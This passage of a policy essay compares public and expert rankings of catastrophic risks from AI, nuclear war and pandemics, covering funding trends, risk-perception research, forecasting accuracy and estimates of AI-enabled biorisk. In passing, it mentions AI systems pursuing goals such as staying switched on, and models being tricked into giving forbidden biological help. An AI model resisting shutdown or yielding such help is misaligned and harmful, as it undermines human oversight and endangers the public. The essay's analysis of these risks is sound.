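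Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 makes the test stronger, because more Britons then saw nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction. The MacArthur Foundation still kept to its plan to leave nuclear work. Evaluators of the final grants told the foundation that it had left "at a sensitive moment", with global risks heightened. But this is only one foundation, and it didn't cut only nuclear work. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that it wound down four large programmes within a few years. Nuclear groups suffered most because they had so few other donors.

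The field had been shrinking for decades. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite a count showing that the number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The end of the Cold War could explain the later decline, but the number had already fallen by 20 by 1988. Some funders thought arms control had stalled, and others doubted that private money had made much difference. Persbo and Seyle both work for groups that would benefit from more nuclear funding, though this doesn't affect the count.

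More recently, recorded giving on nuclear issues fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020, before MacArthur announced its decision. Part of the drop may be due to timing, if the database records a large grant in the year a foundation awards it rather than spreading it over several years.

Other donors have replaced only some of the money. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million. Carnegie says the first round attracted nearly 500 applications and funded 12 projects with $5.44 million. With that many applicants, a shortage of ideas is unlikely to be the main constraint.

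Some of the remaining money for nuclear risk now goes to work that involves AI. Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund supports research on how new technologies, particularly AI, affect the control of nuclear weapons and the risk of escalation. Such grants could be counted as spending on either nuclear risk or AI risk.

### How the public would spend the money

The most useful survey of the public's spending priorities includes AI, but it predates ChatGPT by about five years. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman asked 3,000 Americans to compare randomly chosen pairs from a list of 100 dangers. Depending on the question, they chose which of the two the federal government should spend more to reduce, which did more harm, or which the government had more responsibility to deal with. The more often respondents chose a danger, the higher it ranked.

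| Danger (rank out of 100) | Priority for total spending | Priority for an extra $1 billion | Harm last year | Potential harm in a disastrous year | Government responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological terrorism | 14 | 9 | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 27 | 96 | 5 | 1 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 35 | 88 | 22 | 19 |
| Climate change | 38 | 53 | 79 | 61 | 28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 86 | 95 | 97 | 69 |
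| Asteroid collision | 97 | 94 | 100 | 85 | 83 |

Cancer, heart disease and terrorism were the top three priorities for total spending. People knew that terrorism killed relatively few Americans, but they considered it very unfair to its victims and a problem for the government to address. Across all 100 dangers, these two judgments predicted spending priorities much better than perceived harm did. The survey can't show that the judgments caused the priorities, because people may decide they want money spent on something and then call it the government's job.

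AI and nuclear war ranked almost equally low for recent harm. They differed in how much damage people could imagine and in how responsible people thought the government was for each. Both judgments about AI have probably changed. Most Americans now want the government to regulate AI, so AI would probably rank well above 88th if Friedman's study were repeated.

Choosing between two risks is easier than dividing a budget among several. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three unnamed disasters, any of which could end humanity. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. The analysis covered 2,072 people across two experiments.

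Humanity survives only if it avoids all three disasters, so its overall chance of survival is the three separate chances multiplied together. The best choice is therefore the one that raises a chance by the largest proportion, even if another choice adds more percentage points. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% chance to 9% more than doubles it and gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the 40% chance to 80% only doubles it and gives 3.2%.

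Most people correctly spent more on disasters that money could do more to prevent, but they gave too little extra to the ones humanity was least likely to survive. They also divided the money too evenly. Telling them the key ratio in the calculation did not help.

The mistake may matter less for real threats than for the invented ones in the experiment. In 2022, specialists forecast roughly a 97% chance that humanity would survive AI and a 99.5% chance that it would survive nuclear weapons. If those forecasts are right, the chances are so close that the best choice depends almost entirely on how much risk each dollar removes. People's habit of spreading money evenly could still lead them to choose badly, as could strong feelings about AI or nuclear war, which the experiment avoided by leaving the disasters unnamed.

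No survey appears to have asked the public what it would pay to remove the risk of extinction from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) provides the closest figure. In its economic model, an ideal planner would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk. That figure depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't measure what people would agree to pay.

### Which comes first, the ranking or the money?

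The public's ranking can't have started the funding of AI safety. Coefficient Giving began funding the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and AI was still near the bottom of the Munich index for the G7 in 2021.

Expert opinion probably had more influence. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster partly because experts now expect powerful AI sooner. It also cites AI companies' revenue and its own staff's experience of using AI. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. The public warnings of September came later, so they cannot explain this spending.

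Money could also affect the rankings. Donors have funded many of the researchers who study AI risk and some of the people who publicise it. According to Manifund, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, runs a programme for people who make online content about AI safety. Such work might lead the public to rank AI higher, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

Rapid progress in AI is a likely cause of both the higher rankings and the extra money. It alarms some of the public, persuades some experts that the danger is closer and makes investors in AI companies richer. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* argues that AI wealth and the expectation that powerful AI will arrive soon now determine even the budgets for mosquito nets and vaccinations. If donors were responding only to AI's higher rank, the other causes they fund should not have gained so much at the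 same time.

More philanthropic money is probably coming. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists could eventually spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. Finding good uses for the money may be harder than raising it. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of donors who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years but have too few advisers to find and check projects.

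A long fall in the value of AI companies would help show whether wealth or perceived danger has more influence on giving to AI safety. If giving then dropped while experts' forecasts stayed the same, wealth would look like the stronger influence.

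## Should policy follow the public's ranking, the experts' or neither?

Governments have good reasons not to copy either ranking. Experts know more than the public about how each threat works, but nobody has shown that they can forecast an AI catastrophe, and they disagree widely. The public gets many facts wrong, but it cares about consent and fairness, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. Neither ranking shows which measures would reduce a risk.

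### The case for the experts

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended experts in a long dispute with Paul Slovic, the psychologist who studied dread and unfamiliarity. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) distinguishes technocrats, who want governments to follow the evidence, from populists, who think a democratic government should respond to what its citizens fear.

Sunstein's main evidence comes from Slovic's own research. Slovic compared ordinary people with toxicologists and found that many ordinary people thought no exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe. Many also thought natural chemicals were generally less harmful than artificial ones. Most toxicologists rejected both ideas. Sunstein concludes that people often treat danger as all or nothing and expect governments to remove it completely, which would mean spending heavily on tiny risks.

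In 1993 Stephen Breyer, who later became a Supreme Court justice, proposed creating a body of specialists from many fields to move resources from small problems to large ones. Elected politicians could still overrule it. Sunstein supports the idea and argues that a better allocation could save tens of thousands of lives, tens of billions of dollars or both.

The argument is most convincing for threats with a long record. In YouGov's 2025 poll on extinction, more Americans chose an asteroid than a volcano or AI, yet superforecasters gave asteroids and other non-human causes only a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. YouGov set no deadline, so its respondents may have been thinking of a much longer period. But a government that used their ranking to plan for this century would probably spend too much on asteroids.

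### The case for the public

Slovic accepts that people make mistakes about numbers, but argues that they also consider things experts miss. They care about the qualities that make a risk dreaded or unfamiliar, such as a lack of choice or control, and about whether it is unfairly distributed or threatens future generations. Two hazards with the same expected death toll can differ on all of these. Slovic calls this way of judging risk a "rival rationality" and says experts should respect it.

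People can know the numbers and still disagree with experts about what to do. At Breyer's 1994 confirmation hearing, then-Senator Joe Biden said Americans had no doubt that coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactions did, but feared a reactor more. Biden called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

AI fits this argument well. A few companies build the most advanced systems and collect much of the profit, while everyone else bears the risk without having agreed to it. No one imposes the risk of an asteroid strike, so a person could reasonably want more done about AI than about asteroids, even if the two were equally likely to end humanity.

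Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, add that people's fears reflect their views of how society should work. Someone who distrusts big business, for example, may see industrial pollution as more dangerous than someone who admires it. On this view, handing decisions to experts in cost-benefit analysis corrects errors but also removes the public's idea of a good society from the law.

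### Errors or values?

Sunstein doubts that Slovic's research shows a rival rationality. Participants rated each hazard on scales for dread and consent that the researchers supplied, rather than raising these qualities themselves. Someone who wrongly thought pesticides killed huge numbers of people might have rated them as dreadful because of that mistake.

Some of the rankings are also hard to explain with these qualities. Participants ranked smoking ninth among 90 hazards and marijuana 85th, although people choose to use both. Pesticides came seventh and X-rays 30th. Sunstein suggests that people know why doctors use X-rays but rarely think about what pesticides do for the supply and price of fruit, so they see only the danger of pesticides.

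Slovic's qualities may also distinguish catastrophic risks less well than everyday ones. People choose to ski and have less choice about eating a food preservative, but nobody chooses a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI takeover, and an ordinary person can't control any of them. The main remaining differences are who creates the risk, who benefits from it and whether future generations would exist afterwards. These are good reasons to treat AI differently from an asteroid, but they don't clearly justify ranking AI above nuclear weapons.

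The two sides are closer than they seem. Sunstein agrees that governments should pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid or cause unusual suffering, and that regulators need public trust. He wants governments to respond "to people's values, not to their errors". They can do that only if someone can reliably identify the errors, which is much easier for pesticides than for AI.

### Choosing measures instead of threats

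A third view is that governments shouldn't rank whole threats, because they can't reduce "AI risk" or "nuclear risk" in general. They choose between particular measures, such as outside audits of AI companies, better warning systems for missile attacks and larger stocks of vaccines. The best measure may address a smaller threat, as the EPA's advisers recognised in 1990.

Sunstein describes a case in which thinking about the measure changed people's minds. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the risk was small. Many turned against the work when they learned it would close schools for weeks, even though they had learned nothing new about asbestos. Support for slowing AI might similarly depend on what people expect to lose.

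Williams, who summarised the 2022 tournament's results on biological risks with the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that participants who forecast whole threats also had to guess which policies governments would adopt, because they gave all-things-considered estimates. A low estimate can therefore mean that a threat is minor, or that the forecaster expects governments to deal with it. In the second case, a government that used the estimate as a reason to do nothing would remove the basis for it. Williams suggests asking forecasters to estimate the risk under different policies instead.

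Rankings would still help governments decide where to look first, since nobody can evaluate every possible measure against every threat. A rough ranking is enough for that, even if it doesn't settle whether AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear war.

### How good the forecasts were

A review of Sunstein's *Risk and Reason* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that showing the public to be wrong about risks doesn't show that the experts are right. The 2022 tournament allows a limited test of the experts' accuracy, since the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known by 2025.

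AI improved much faster than most participants expected. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
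| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better, but they were still surprised. The four outcomes are also weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because rapid progress in language models probably explains all of them.

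Specialists predicted progress in climate technology less accurately than superforecasters did. Making hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000.

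Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the third percentile of participants. This supports relying on experts over the public on questions of fact. However, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that trends would continue. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, so governments should prefer a combined forecast to the opinion of one prominent expert.

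None of this shows who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risks. A government can't adopt the most accurate forecasters' ranking, because those forecasters don't agree on one.

Experts and superforecasters agreed more closely when they had history to work from. According to Williams, teams usually put the historical chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1–0.5% a year. Several noted that this implied a 20–24% chance by 2100, but most forecasters thought modern medicine had lowered the risk. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that for natural pathogens, the specialists' median was 8% and the superforecasters' was 4%. For extinction caused by any pathogen, which has no precedent, the specialists' median was 1.01%,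 more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%.

### Why the forecasters barely converged

One explanation for the lack of agreement is that the discussions were too shallow. A superforecaster quoted in *The Extinction Tournament* complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions and asked everyone to work on at least 15. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and participants had little time to find out why others disagreed.

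The institute's follow-up project with 22 people largely rules this out. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI alone and, according to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, came to understand each other's arguments, but they still converged very little.

Karger had hoped the two sides disagreed about events in the next few years, since time would then show who was right. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. The groups began about 25 percentage points apart, and the answer to the best question would be expected to close only about one point of that gap.

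Much of the disagreement was about timing, with the sceptics mainly expecting any disaster to come later. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important areas by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly terrible outcome at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Timing matters for policy because an immediate halt to development makes much more sense if disaster is expected sooner, while some preparations, such as training people to evaluate AI systems, would be useful in either case.

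The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. They also made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, when events could prove them wrong. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that supports their existing views when nobody can check the result soon.

A more charitable explanation is that someone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet should give low estimates for the next few years and high ones later. Misjudging other people's opinions is also a different mistake from misjudging AI. And reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the group's view, works badly when most of the group is wrong, as it was about progress in AI. Three months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting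 contests suit extinction risks poorly, because feedback comes slowly and there are few good short-term signs of the long-term outcome.

### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

Specialists' estimates may be high partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. Recruitment can add to this effect. The tournament's 14 biological experts included eight graduate students, and the organisers found some participants through groups concerned with existential risk. Williams warns that these experts do not represent the field. Only seven answered the final survey on catastrophic pathogens.

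Experts' views of risk also vary with their employers. Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests a similar pattern among AI experts. It surveyed 111 of them, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

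| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field's study included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that also supported the study, so their averages are very uncertain. About 90% of the people Field contacted did not reply, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to answer.

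Respondents also reported how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different aims to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. While 21% knew it at least fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers.

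The gap was larger for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who weren't.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but people may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. Field had participants read a short passage, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news story about AI, and found no clear difference in how much the two groups' views changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that knowledge causes concern. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so each side could say the other lacks relevant expertise.

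But selection into safety research can't explain all expert concern. Field cites a much larger survey of AI researchers, most of whom don't specialise in safety. Roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. These researchers also chose their field and may overrate how powerful AI will become, but they have professional reasons to hope it will be safe.

### How AI changes the risk of an epidemic

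Even perfect experts would struggle to rank AI against pathogens, because AI can make an epidemic more likely. The best estimates of this effect come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which covered both the effect of new AI abilities and how far safeguards would reduce the risk. The table shows the study's forecasts for 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

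The final column is a calculation that assumes the yearly risk stays constant.

| Situation | Specialists' median, yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

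Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and make them harder to trick into giving forbidden help. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

The baseline may have been out of date when the institute published it. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. If the specialists stood by their answers, their estimate should then have been close to 1.5%. They might instead have decided that the test was a poor measure of what an attacker could do.

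The figures are also less precise than they look. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus sounds more dangerous than doing well on a test, yet specialists gave it the lower estimate. They may have been thinking of viruses worse than influenza when they considered the test, or given similar answers to anything alarming.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a simple model. If AI helped many more science graduates make viruses and plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. In the model, that increase adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Both studies rely partly on expert judgment, so their agreement only modestly supports the result.

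Estimates like these are more useful to a government than a ranking because they quantify a measure's benefit. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. That would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, or about 12,000 if each killed 1.4 million. Officials could compare those figures with the cost of the safeguards without deciding whether to classify the danger as an AI risk or a biological one.

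### Counting the same risk twice

Suppose AI has raised the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, as in the specialists' forecasts. Anyone ranking the risks has to choose among at least three ways to record that increase.

| Method | Counted under pathogens | Counted under AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what kills people | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| By what added the risk | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
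| Each field counts everything it could prevent | 1.5% | 1.2% | 2.7% |

Pathogens rank first by one method and AI by another, although nobody disagrees about the danger. The last method counts 1.2 percentage points twice. It is still a sensible way to compare what prevention could achieve, since preventing AI from helping would remove 1.2 points and preventing every human-caused epidemic would remove 1.5. But it would be a mistake to add the two figures together, or to set budgets as if they measured separate dangers.

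The categories can also leave gaps. The tournament's biological experts gave much higher estimates than superforecasters for deaths from engineered pathogens, but the two groups gave similar estimates for laboratory leaks and for biological weapons used by states or by other people or organisations. Williams suggests that some experts may have imagined an AI releasing a pathogen by itself, which fits neither category.

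The same difficulty affects nuclear war. If a faulty AI system reported an incoming attack and a president launched missiles in response, the deaths would count under both AI and nuclear war. War could also affect AI risk. In Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, a war lasting at least a year between major powers was one of the events that would most change the concerned group's estimate of AI risk. Karger thinks they expected such a war to speed up investment in AI, which could make biological attacks easier.

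Political breakdown is even harder to separate from AI risk, because it can result from AI, lead to careless AI development, or both. An authoritarian government could use AI to keep power and then ignore warnings about the next system. So experts who attribute two-thirds of catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid may be counting many deaths that others would attribute to war, disease or politics.

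Forecasters could avoid the problem by estimating once the probability of each kind of event, such as an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and then estimating how much lower it would be without AI. The overlap between the answers would be explicit, and nobody would need to fit them into a single list.

### Panels that combine facts and values

Slovic wants the public to share power over decisions about risk. Kahan and colleagues likewise call for procedures that are rational but respect different worldviews. Their paper, *Fear of Democracy*, offers little on how to build such procedures, and *Risk regulation* (2006), a post on a law blog, criticizes it for this.

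Sunstein warns that when people who already lean the same way talk together, they tend to end up with more extreme views. Reassurance can also backfire, because bad news about a risk affects people more than good news. A panel of people already frightened of AI, or already dismissive of it, could become more convinced of their view without being better informed.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method in the 1990s that addresses some of these problems. Specialists define the risks so that they don't overlap, then write a short summary of each, covering the expected deaths and injuries, the uncertainty, and qualities such as how well people understand the risk and can control it. Participants rank the risks alone, discuss them in a group and agree on a joint ranking, then rank them alone again. They also say how much each quality matters to them, so the researchers can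 check whether the participants' rankings match their stated values.

In one test, 218 risk managers ranked dangers to pupils at an imaginary school. The two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent, different groups ranked the dangers similarly, and most participants were satisfied with the result. This is encouraging, but risk managers are used to such comparisons, and the dangers at the school were far more familiar than an AI catastrophe.

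The record in government is less impressive. After the EPA's study in 1987, more than 20 American states compared their own environmental risks, often through committees of citizens, scientists and officials. Some of these comparisons contributed to new programmes, but it is hard to show that they changed spending much. A committee could change its ranking in a few months, but laws and existing budgets still determined most of what an agency did.

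AI would also make it harder to maintain the division of labour these panels depend on, in which specialists are supposed to supply the facts and participants the values. A summary of the risk of extinction from AI would have to include both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the specialists' estimate of 3%. Participants would then have to settle the hardest factual question themselves, though they are less equipped to do so than either group.

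A panel could do more with a specific proposal, such as screening DNA orders. Specialists could estimate a range for how much screening would reduce the risk of an epidemic and explain what it would cost laboratories. Participants could then decide how much delay and expense to accept, and who should pay.
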